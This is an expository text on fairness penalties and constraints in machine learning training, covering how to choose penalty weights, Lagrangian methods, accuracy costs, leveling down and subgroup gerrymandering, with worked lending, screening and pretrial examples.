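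Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a case where a weighted sum can reach nothing except the two extremes. The model has one parameter, x, between 0 and π/2. Its loss is cos x, which falls from 1 to 0 as x rises, and the quantity to limit is sin x, which rises from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted x is about 0.52, where the loss is 0.87. The penalized total is

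cos x + λ sin x

For every λ, the graph of this total is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end. The total is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. A λ below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and a λ above 1 gives x = 0, which removes the penalized quantity entirely but gives the highest possible loss. Raising λ from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the model from one extreme to the other. When λ is about 0.58, the total has a slope of zero at the right answer, but that point is the top of the arch, so training would move away from it in either direction.

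### When a right weight exists

Penalties work better if the loss and the penalized quantity are both convex functions of the parameters, meaning roughly that each is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips. Ramirez and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the best permitted model then minimizes the loss plus the weighted penalty for some λ. The slopes of the two terms cancel at that model, and because their sum is also bowl-shaped, any point where its slope is zero is a lowest point.

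In a simple convex case, the gap g is the only parameter and the loss is (1 − g)²/2. The total, (1 − g)²/2 + λg, is lowest at g = 1 − λ. A limit of 0.4 therefore requires a λ of 0.6, while a λ of 0.5 would leave a gap of 0.5 and a λ of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.3. The right λ is the slope of the trade-off curve at the limit, which is the extra loss per unit of gap removed. A developer would have to know this slope before training, and usually has no way to find it.

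Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, so there may be no right weight for the penalty. To check whether the trade-off curve bulges near the limit, the developer would have to find the best models around that limit, which is the original problem.

### Searching for a weight

Ramirez and colleagues tested the search on a small problem. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. This requirement conflicts with accuracy because only half the points belong to class 0. They tried a weight of zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100.

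| Weight | Average probability of class 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.46 (13 values) | 50–51% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 54% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 74% |
| 4.6 | 89% | 50% |
| 10 to 100 (4 values) | 95–99.5% | 50% |

None of the 20 weights tested came within a percentage point of the target. Of those that met the requirement, 2.15 came closest, with an accuracy of 74%. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training, so the user sets a step size instead. When the same 20 values were used as step sizes, the method hit the target with 15 of them, with an accuracy of 84%. It missed with the five smallest, including zero, which leaves the weight unchanged.

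The choice of grid partly explains this contrast. The Lagrangian method produced a weight of 1.83, which falls between two neighboring values in the sweep, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep may well have found a suitable weight. Still, the useful range is narrow. At a weight of 1 the requirement barely affects the classifier, and by 4.6 the classifier is only guessing.

A finer search requires a full training run for each penalty weight it tries. In another test, the same researchers wanted a digit-recognition network with about half of its connections switched off. They started with one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried a value in between. It took seven runs to get within a percentage point of the target.

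A weight found by such a search may not suit the next problem, because the effect of λ depends on the scales of the loss and the penalty. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tried weights from 0.2 to 1.8 for a penalty on the demographic parity gap and from 50 to 450 for a penalty on statistical dependence. For the prejudice remover, it tried weights no higher than 0.45, whereas Kamishima and colleagues had gone up to 30. Some weights do carry over, however. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) used a weight of 20 for a penalty on a network's internal features across several image datasets and nearly all the training methods it tried. It reduced the weight to 1 for a method that counts some examples 50 times, so that the penalty's gradient would not interfere with the extra emphasis on those examples.

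### How sensitive real models are

The range of useful weights for a fairness penalty can be equally narrow on real data. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict which people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000. They penalized the difference in accuracy between white and nonwhite people, and measured how far the groups' difference in average loss exceeded a limit of 0.005.

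| λ | Loss | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

A λ of 1 roughly halved the violation without increasing the loss. At a λ of 4, the loss was close to that of an untrained network, about 0.7, so the network had learned almost nothing about income.

λ was even harder to set on the loan data of Troxell and colleagues. Small increases made the model give everyone the same answer, whether the penalty used the squared gap or its absolute value. They gave up looking for a good λ and set it to 1,000. The model then met the limits in all 25 random splits of the data, but its AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, was about 45% lower than with their own method. On employee wages, where they set ten limits, the model met one limit with a weight of 0.01 or 1, nine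 with a weight of 10, and all ten with a weight of 100. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 increased the squared error by 12% without meeting any more limits.

Liu and colleagues designed a penalty that may be easier to use. It compares the whole distribution of scores in each group instead of only the averages, so it would register differences that cancel out in the averages. The stability they report over a broad range is for a second weight, on an ordinary penalty that keeps the network's parameters small. Raising that weight 10,000-fold lowered the demographic parity gap in census data from 7.2 to 4.2 percentage points. Raising the fairness weight only fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, lowered the gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, and doubling it to 0.1 made the gap noticeably larger.

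Their evidence on the trade-off is more favorable. As they tuned for higher accuracy on the census data, the gap rose abruptly at about 82% accuracy with the rival penalties and 85% with theirs. On a newer census dataset, the advantage was only half a point.

Chance makes such comparisons harder. Ganesh and colleagues ran seven fairness methods on seven datasets, varying the penalty weight λ, the batch size, the learning rate, the network's architecture and the random seed, which fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the data. No method did best in every setting. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well in other settings failed to converge. Once tuned, several methods offered similar trade-offs on almost every dataset. A developer who trains only one model at each λ cannot tell the effect of λ from the effect of the seed.

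Chance also affects individual predictions. On one set of census data, 17% of people got different predictions from different unpenalized models of similar accuracy, and the share was 30% for models trained with a penalty on the parity gap.

### Letting the weight move

A developer can instead state the limit and let training find the weight. The requirement that a measured quantity stay within a stated limit is a constraint, and the limit is its level. The Lagrangian method enforces it with a penalty whose weight changes during training. Each round has two steps:

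1. Measure the gap and update the weight: new λ = λ + step size × (gap − limit), or zero if the result would be negative.
2. Move the model's parameters a small step against the slope of loss + λ × gap, using the new λ.

λ usually starts at zero. It rises while the gap exceeds the limit and falls while the gap is below it. The process can come to rest in only two ways: with the gap exactly at the limit, or with the gap below the limit and λ at zero. If the step size for λ is zero, λ never moves, and the method is the same as training with a fixed penalty. The extra arithmetic is slight. In two tests by Ramirez and colleagues, it added about 5% and under 2% to the time for a training run.

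The first step needs the size of the gap but not its slope, so it can use the gap in approval rates itself. Only the second step needs a smooth surrogate.

A λ that never stops growing often means that the model cannot meet the constraint. With tight constraints on the gaps in both the false positive rate and the positive predictive value, at least one weight would keep growing, a sign that the criteria conflict. A developer using fixed penalties would not see this sign.

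Small batches can distort the first step. If the model approves half of each group overall and a batch contains 20 people from each, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 12.5 percentage points. A λ based on that figure would keep rising even though the model approves both groups at the same rate. One remedy, used by Kliachkin and colleagues, is to limit the difference in each direction separately, so that chance errors mostly cancel over time.

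### Overshooting and damping

The weight can also swing back and forth. Suppose the simple convex model from earlier has a limit of 0.4, a correct λ of 0.6, and a gap that starts at 1, with step sizes of 1 for λ and 0.5 for the gap.

| Round | λ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
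| 7 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The gap falls to its limit in round 2. By then λ has reached 0.9, because it has been adding up the excess over the limit since the start. A λ this high keeps pushing the gap down, to 0.25. λ then falls too far, and the gap rises above the limit again after round 6.

In this example the swings shrink until λ settles at 0.6. In the cosine example they do not, because even at the right λ the right answer is at the top of an arch, so any small error grows. Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain method either circled the answer or got stuck at one end. Something similar would happen with the lender's three models if training always picked the one with the lowest total. λ would rise while the lender used A. Once λ passed one-third, the lender would switch to B, and λ would then fall until the lender switched back to A, without ever selecting C.

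The usual remedy is damping, which adds a term proportional to the current excess to the running total. This combination is known as proportional-integral (PI) control. In the simple convex model, adding the current excess once raises λ to 1.2 in round 1, which takes the gap straight to 0.4. The extra term is then zero, λ drops to 0.6, and nothing changes after that. The numbers in this example are unusually convenient, but in general damping lowers the penalty weight as the gap closes, rather than only after the gap overshoots.

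This damping is equivalent to adding a second penalty on the squared distance from the limit. The second penalty bends the total upward on both sides of the limit and, if strong enough, turns the top of the arch into a dip. With damping, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer to the cosine problem at all eight limits they tried.

A fixed weight can work too, if the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. The lender's models then have totals of 0.30 + 0.08λ for A, 0.35 for B and 0.34 for C, so C has the lowest total for any λ above 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties on the whole gap but exempt penalties on the excess alone.

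Damping adds a setting to tune, so constrained training can still require a search over settings. Kliachkin and colleagues report that constrained methods were less sensitive to their settings than the penalty, but their figures show this clearly only for the damped Lagrangian type. Its loss on the Oklahoma data stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 across 12 combinations of settings. Another constrained method's loss ranged from 0.41 to 0.68, about as widely as the penalty's.

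On a second task, with five groups defined by marital status, a carefully tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods. Kliachkin and colleagues also point out that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for this kind of problem, and a model that meets a constraint in training may still violate it on new data.

### Building the limit into the output

Troxell and colleagues remove the penalty from training by adding a final layer to the network. The layer replaces the raw scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores that meets the limit, measured by total squared change. With two groups of equal size, it lowers every score in one group and raises every score in the other by the same amount.

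Unlike a correction applied afterward, this layer is part of training, so the network can adapt to the adjustment. On the wage data, the layer met all ten limits with an error of 0.0834, compared with 0.0933 for the penalty that met them all. The difference was far larger when networks had to judge whether people in photographs were smiling. Networks with the layer were right 81% to 92% of the time, while penalized networks that met the same limit were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

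Meeting the limit therefore did not require giving up on the task. The penalized networks had collapsed for some other reason, most likely because a very large λ made the penalty's gradient much larger than the loss's. But the comparison is uneven. The layer uses each person's group to adjust the scores, and the limit was extremely strict. When Troxell and colleagues loosened the limit tenfold, the best penalized network recovered to about 70%. They also compared the layer only with fixed weights, not with a Lagrangian method that adjusts λ during training.

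The layer equalizes average scores, which is weaker than equalizing decisions. In the lender's original example, the average scores were 0.60 and 0.40. With a limit of 0.01, the layer would subtract 0.095 from every score in group A and add 0.095 to every score in group B, bringing the averages to 0.505 and 0.495. Group A's scores would then be 0.705 and 0.205, and group B's 0.895 and 0.395, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the lender would still approve 60 people in group A and 20 in group B. Troxell and colleagues chose averages because approval rates change in jumps, which would make the layer's calculation impractical.

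Because the layer works on batches, a person's score depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues let individual batches break the limit and adjust λ during prediction to keep the long-run average within it. Small batches still reduced accuracy. On a task that asked whether people were over 30, one network was right 77% of the time with batches of 256 and 59% with batches of 14. The layer also did worse than other methods on 6 to 8 of 32 simulated datasets, all with tight limits on the range of permitted predictions.

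When the limit is binding, the layer cancels exactly the part of the gradient that would change the gap, so the network underneath receives no signal to narrow the gap in its raw scores. The guarantee covers the final scores and is not evidence that the network has learned to treat the groups alike. A penalty at least acts on the network's own parameters.

### A limit that others can check

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit on the gap makes developers more accountable than a penalty weighted by λ. Anyone with the right data can test the claim that a model's gap is at most five percentage points, but reporting that λ was 3 makes no claim about the model's behavior. A developer who raises the limit from five points to eight has visibly relaxed the requirement, while lowering λ can have the same effect and pass for routine tuning. Their example is a classifier that is supposed to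 have no fairness gap. Its developers accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy, then evaluate it on accuracy alone and never report the gap.

This is a good argument for publishing a limit, but it does not settle how to train the model. A regulator could require a gap of at most five points and test the finished model, whether the lender had used a fixed λ, a moving one or a special layer. Developers can still evade a stated limit in some ways. Since gaps vary with the seed, a developer can train many models and report the one that happened to look fairest on the test data. A developer can also state the limit in terms of average scores. The lender in the example above would meet that limit while approving three times as many people in one group as in the other.

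Some values have no natural threshold, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits them better. A penalty rewards every reduction in the gap, while a constraint rewards reductions only until the gap reaches the limit. If the limit is five points, a model with a gap of 5.1 is unacceptable however accurate it is, but reducing a gap from 4.9 to 1 brings no benefit. The lender chose C, although B has a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.12 and only 0.01 more loss. A lender that cared about equality for its own sake might well prefer B, but both models satisfy the constraint, so B gets no credit for its smaller gap. Once a model's gap is below the limit, λ falls to zero and training can let the gap widen again, up to the limit.

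A constraint still requires a moral choice, now about the limit instead of λ. With a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.12, the lender would have had to choose B, and optimization theory can't determine which limit is right. But a limit is easier to discuss than λ. Applicants and regulators can argue about a 12-point gap in approval rates, while few of them could say whether λ should be 0.3 or 0.4.

After training, the constrained method also shows how much loss a stricter limit would add, because the final λ is the slope of the trade-off curve at the limit. In the test with the 70% target, the final λ was 1.83, so raising the target by one percentage point would add about 0.018 to the loss. People setting a limit can use this figure to judge whether a stricter one is worth the extra prediction error, but it does not show whose predictions would get worse.

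## What the penalty costs in accuracy and who pays

Suppose a lender can predict repayment perfectly. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would repay, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves those 70 people and makes no mistakes. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share of each group, so it has to make some mistakes.

| Common approval rate | Repayers refused in group A | Defaulters approved in group B | Total errors |
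|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 35% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Between approval rates of 20% and 50%, each extra percentage point corrects one error in group A and creates one in group B, so the total number of errors stays at 30. Outside that range, the total rises. At 10%, for example, the lender refuses 40 repayers in group A and 10 in group B.

Every row satisfies demographic parity with the same accuracy, so neither criterion favors one row over another. Who bears the errors therefore depends on profit margins and group sizes, which have nothing to do with fairness. If a default costs the lender more than a repaid loan earns, 20% is the most profitable rate, and the lender achieves parity by refusing reliable applicants in group A. If group A had 900 applicants, 450 of whom would repay, a rate of 20% would cause 270 errors and a rate of 50% still only 30, so a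 model trained for accuracy would adopt the larger group's rate.

### Why a limit cannot raise accuracy on the same data

The best model that meets a fairness limit can't be more accurate than the best model overall, because the limit only narrows the choice of models. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, define the cost of fairness as the difference in error between the two. Tightening the limit can only rule out more models, so this difference never shrinks. It is zero as long as the best model overall already meets the limit.

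They also worked out what the best penalized model does. In lending terms, with a penalty proportional to the gap in approval rates and two groups of equal size, it approves an applicant when

chance of repaying > 0.5 + λ × (chance of belonging to group A − 0.5)

If the model takes each applicant's group as an input and λ is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Otherwise, the cutoff depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to group A, given their features. A member of group B whose features suggest a 90% chance of belonging to group A faces a cutoff of 0.58 instead of 0.4. Part of the burden therefore falls on atypical members of the group that the penalty is supposed to help. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar individual cutoffs for several protected attributes at once.

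Changing a decision reduces accuracy less when the applicant was closer to the original cutoff. Refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying raises the chance of an error by 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%. Refusing someone with a 59% chance raises it by 18 points. Parity reduces accuracy only slightly when many people are near the cutoff, or when the features that predict repayment carry little information about group membership.

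The result holds only if accuracy and fairness are measured on the same population and training finds the best model in each case. Real training often doesn't find the best model, so a penalized model can beat a poorly tuned unpenalized one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites earlier work in which sensible tuning alone made models fairer without any loss in performance.

### A large cost in Broward County

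In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated the cost for pretrial detention, using the COMPAS data from Broward County. They assumed that every violent crime does equal harm and every detention has an equal cost. Under those assumptions, the rule that prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions applies one risk cutoff to everyone, while demographic parity or equal false positive rates generally require a separate cutoff for each race.

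"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" used its own risk model, trained on 3,377 defendants, to compare rules that each detained 30% of them. The rule that applied the same risk cutoff to everyone detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime within two years, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

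| Requirement | Detainees whom the single cutoff would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Of every 100 people detained under demographic parity, 17 would have been released under the single cutoff, and 17 riskier people are released in their place. These 17 detainees are all white, because parity lowers the cutoff for white defendants and raises it for Black defendants. Parity also harms the victims of the additional crimes, who are not counted in either group's error rates.

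These losses depend on detaining exactly 30% of defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a county could instead offer social services or supervision outside jail. Their measure also leaves out long-term effects and counts arrests rather than crimes.

### When the records are wrong

If the records are biased, accuracy on them is the wrong measure, and a fairness constraint can bring a model closer to the truth. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data*, under assumptions about how bias enters the data.

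Suppose the best possible lender would approve 90 particular applicants in group B, 60 of whom would repay. The training data are missing two-thirds of group B's repayers, perhaps because past loan officers turned them away. That leaves only 20 repayers and 30 defaulters among similar applicants in the data, so the most accurate rule on those records is to refuse them all. In reality, refusing all 90 applicants would be the correct decision for 30 of them, while approving them all would be correct for 60.

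Equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among repayers, can prevent this mistake. Because the missing repayers disappeared at random, the best lender still approves the same share of those who remain, so it satisfies equal opportunity. A lender that refuses everyone in group B approves none of that group's repayers, so to satisfy equal opportunity it would also have to refuse everyone in group A. If group A is large and its records are reliable, that would reduce accuracy far too much.

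Other criteria do worse at this. Suppose half of each group would repay, repayment can be predicted perfectly, and the data are missing half of group B's repayers. Repayers then make up a third of group B's records and half of group A's, so demographic parity on the records rules out approving exactly the people who would repay. Equalized odds works when repayers are missing but fails when the records mislabel some of group B's repayers as defaulters. Approving those repayers is correct but counts as a false positive, so group B has a higher false positive rate than group A, which equalized odds doesn't allow.

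The proof assumes that the groups have equal true base rates, that prediction is equally hard in both, and that data are unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any data distribution, provided the most accurate model is already fair and robust. Blum and Stangl's own conditions can also be far from met. Suppose the groups are equally large, even the best lender is wrong 40% of the time, and only a tenth of group B's repayers remain in the data. By their formula, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on those records is to refuse everyone in both groups.

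A more ambitious version of the argument concerns records that are accurate but reflect injustice. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* recounts that Michael Wick and colleagues (2019) simulated fair labels for their test data and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. The paper explains this result using a hypothetical world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. A fairness constraint moves a model trained on real data closer to the predictions that would be correct in that world.

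This claim differs from Blum and Stangl's, in which repayers are missing from the records and a constrained lender makes better loans in the real world. If the records correctly show that discrimination left one group poorer and less able to repay, a constrained lender matches the imagined world better but still has more defaults in the real one. There may be good reasons to accept the extra defaults, but measuring accuracy against the imagined world hides them.

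### Four programs with almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programs with a fixed number of places. The tasks were to choose 500 people in a Kansas county for mental health outreach, apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, 10,000 students in El Salvador for help staying in school, and 1,000 classroom projects for fundraising advice. Their fairness criterion was that recall, the share of those in need whom the program reaches, should be equal across groups, which is the same as requiring equal false negative rates.

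Without adjustment, recall was unequal in every program. In Kansas it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the largest disparity, among the students, was 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each group using one period's data, then tested the cutoffs on later data. Disparities shrank substantially, while the share of selected cases that were correct changed by less than one percentage point in all four programs.

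They suggest two reasons, both of which fit Menon and Williamson's analysis. With few places, people in need are common both just above and just below the cutoff, so swapping people across it only slightly reduces the number in need who are reached. If an outreach program moves 40 of its 500 places from people with a 50% risk to people with a 47% risk, it can expect to reach 1.2 fewer people in need, or 0.24% of the list. Prediction may also have worked about equally well across groups. Where the features are much less predictive for one group, equal recall would require larger adjustments.

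These results are good evidence that the loss of accuracy can be negligible, but they were obtained by adjusting cutoffs rather than adding penalties, and they used a criterion that perfect prediction satisfies. Demographic parity in Broward County was a stricter requirement. Even when the average is stable, some individuals lose, because everyone who gains a place on a list of 500 displaces somebody else.

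### Recent comparisons

Defrance and colleagues compared ten fairness methods, including several penalties. One of their datasets has two sets of labels for 856 students: people's guesses about how the students would do at school, and the actual results. They trained the methods on the guesses. As fairness rose, accuracy fell when measured against other guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. These findings from real data support the argument about biased records, although the dataset is small.

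They also tested the methods on census records of 1.1 million people, predicting who has public health insurance. An unpenalized model had an AUC of 81.2%, and one penalty, from the same researchers' earlier *fairret*, kept it there while meeting every limit they set on gaps in average scores. Limits on yes-or-no decisions were harder to meet. No penalty, at any strength tried, brought the rate of positive decisions within 10% of the overall rate for every sex, race and age group. Only two methods met that limit. Using separate cutoffs for each group gave 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the unpenalized model, and repeatedly retraining on reweighted data gave 49.6%.

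In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) added a fairness term to the training objective of a tabular foundation model. This newer kind of model trains once on a huge number of tables, then makes predictions for a new table from labeled examples, without further training. The fairness term discourages the model's internal features from revealing the protected attribute. The team tested the model on 120 census tasks, combining five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states.

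| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a leading model with no fairness term | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Fair model, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Fair model, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Fair model, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

The four-point drop in accuracy from the leading model to the fair model at λ = 0.7 overstates the effect of the fairness term, because the fair model is also built on a much simpler network. Kenfack and colleagues compared the fair model on ten tasks with the same network trained without the fairness term, and at λ = 0.7 they found very similar accuracy and smaller gaps. Raising λ from 0.7 to 25 lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. It narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 4 points, but the demographic parity gap by only 1.8. Later reductions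 in a gap seem to lower accuracy more than the first ones do.

### Leveling down

Average accuracy and the gap between groups are not enough to show who the penalty made worse off. The gap may have closed because the worse-off group did better or because the better-off group did worse. Closing it by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called leveling down. In the opening example, a common approval rate of 20% is leveling down because 30 reliable people in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one.

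Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods permit this by design. Most of these methods define fairness as equality between groups and then preserve as much accuracy as they can. Lowering one group satisfies equality just as well as raising the other. Raising the worse-off group may require better data or features, which adjusting the objective doesn't supply, so lowering the better-off group is often easier. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted, by default and without defending it, strict egalitarianism, the view that equality matters regardless of how well or badly off everyone is.

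Suppose a hospital can choose among four cancer-screening models, and each group has 100 patients with cancer.

| Model | Cancers found in group A | Cancers found in group B | Total missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| X | 70 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Y | 82 | 74 | 44 | 8 |
| Z | 76 | 75 | 49 | 1 |

If training minimizes the number of missed cancers plus λ times the gap, it selects W when λ is small, then Y and then Z as λ rises, and X once λ exceeds 11. Model X finds fewer cancers than Z in both groups, and its only advantage is that it closes the last point of the gap. Menon and Williamson's measure of fairness can also favor a less accurate model, since a model that decides every case by a coin flip counts as maximally fair.

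Philosophers have long debated whether leveling down is ever an improvement. Derek Parfit objected that if equality is good in itself, then blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, though it helps nobody. An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one value among several, and that unequal treatment can also harm people by marking them as inferior. That reply may justify some loss, but somebody still has to justify the particular loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers seldom report the measurements needed to do so.

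Not every loss to a better-off group is leveling down. When Rodolfa and colleagues moved places on a fixed list from one group to another, the second group gained. If a lender has been approving unreliable applicants in group A out of favoritism, ending that practice corrects an error. A developer can tell these cases apart by publishing each group's results before and after the penalty, along with the gap between the groups.

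### Raising the worst-off group instead

A developer can drop the gap from the objective and minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

total = the larger of (loss in group A, loss in group B)

Training then concentrates on the worse-served group until the other group's loss is equally high. This resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. For the hospital, this objective selects Z, which finds the most cancers in the group with the lower rate. It never ranks X above Z, because making group A worse off cannot improve the score.

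It does not forbid leveling down either. Models W and X both find 70 cancers in group B, so the objective ranks them equally, although W finds 20 more in group A. A second rule has to break such ties, for instance by choosing the model that does best for the next-worst-off group.

The objective can also make predictions much less accurate for everyone else. Moving from Y to Z finds one more cancer in group B and misses six more in group A. If group A had ten times as many patients, the same move would miss 60 more cancers there. The problem is worst when one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, because that group always has the highest loss and training keeps reducing accuracy for other people to achieve tiny gains for that group.

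Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead. If the hospital must find at least 74% of cancers in each group, Y is the best choice because it meets that minimum and misses fewer cancers in total than Z. Lowering the better-off group's rate doesn't help meet a minimum, but somebody must choose the level, and there may be no model that can meet it. The right response may then be to gather better data on the group that falls short, or not to deploy the model.

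Giving each group its own model is another way to avoid trading one group's accuracy for another's, but it needs enough data on every group. Rodolfa and colleagues tried choosing the best-performing model for each group in the Kansas program, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population. The model chosen for that group tended to have scored well by luck and looked better than it was, so the program set aside too few places for Hispanic people and their recall fell short. The approach became competitive only when resampling raised their share above 20%.

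### What happens after the decision

Approving someone who defaults is an error for the lender, and it can also harm the borrower. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In the opening example, the lender without a constraint approves 20 repayers in group B, which raises that group's average score by 15 points. If the lender must approve 50% of each group, it also approves 30 people in group B who default, and the group's average instead falls by 30 points. Group B then has equal access to loans, but its lower scores make future loans harder to get.

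Because prediction is never perfect in practice, some extra approvals can help borrowers. A loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender wants a chance of at least 80%, so it turns away some people who would benefit on average from a loan. Suppose a group of 100 contains 20 people with a 90% chance of repaying, 30 with a 70% chance and 50 with a 40% chance.

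| Share of the group approved, safest first | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the lender's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.8 |
| 65% | +3.8 |
| 80% | −5.3 |

A parity constraint that raised approvals to 50% would help this group. At 65%, the group would still gain, but less than with no constraint, and at 80% its average score would fall. Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018) analyzed a model of this kind in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* and showed that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed in the group. They also found that the criteria help in more cases when the scores contain measurement error. Their model covers only one round of lending, and credit scores don't record how borrowers used the money.

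A lender that makes decisions over many rounds also never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a fairness gap of zero among accepted people does not imply a gap of zero in the population. Measuring equal opportunity only among accepted people is useless, because everyone in that group was accepted and the gap is zero whatever the lender does.

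The lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but prediction errors can hide a gap too. Suppose it wants to check whether the share of people able to repay is becoming equal across groups. It rejects 80% of group B and overestimates the share of those rejected applicants who would repay by 10 points, while its predictions for group A are right on average. Group B's overall share then looks 8 points higher than it is, so if group A's true share is 8 points higher than group B's, the measured gap is zero. Training to reduce the measured gap can even reward such errors.

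Valdrighi and colleagues address this by limiting both the measured gap and the possible bias from the predictions. For this measure, keeping each below 5 points guarantees a true gap of at most 10 points. Their training method also encourages the lender to accept some people it is unsure about, so that it learns whether they repay. In partly simulated environments, the method came close to the fairness and performance of a system with access to every true outcome. In real lending, some of the people accepted for this purpose would default, and they would bear part of the burden of measuring fairness correctly.

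## Fair to the measured groups, unfair to subgroups

A penalty on the gap between men and women counts all women together, so it doesn't measure how a model treats black women or older women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. Adapted to lending, the example has 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of race and sex, and a lender that approves only black men and white women.

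| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so penalties on both gaps would be zero and would not push the model to change. Yet no black woman gets a loan. If repayment is unrelated to race and sex, the lender also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute separately. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

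### The cheapest way to close a gap

This result can occur without anyone intending it. Training lowers a penalty through whichever changes raise the loss least, and those changes may all fall on one part of a group. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups: younger men, older men, younger women and older women. It approves 60% of men and 40% of women, with no difference by age, and then raises women's approval rate to 60%. Among the women it had refused, each younger woman has a 48% chance of repaying and each older woman has a 40% chance.

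| | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 60 | 60 |
| Older men | 60 | 60 |
| Younger women | 40 | 80 |
| Older women | 40 | 40 |

Approving one more younger woman adds 0.04 expected errors, and approving one more older woman adds 0.20. The lender needs to approve 40 more women to close the gap with men, and the 40 who add the fewest expected errors are all younger. The sex gap falls from 20 points to zero, but no more older women are approved than before. A 20-point gap also opens between younger and older applicants, who previously had equal approval rates.

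### Size times disparity

Kearns and colleagues propose limiting unfairness in a large collection of subgroups at once. For approval rates, every subgroup in the collection must satisfy

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

In the first example, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the unfairness to them is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The version of this measure for false positive rates counts only the members of a subgroup who do not have the outcome. By that measure, the COMPAS scores have an unfairness of about 0.028 for Black and white defendants.

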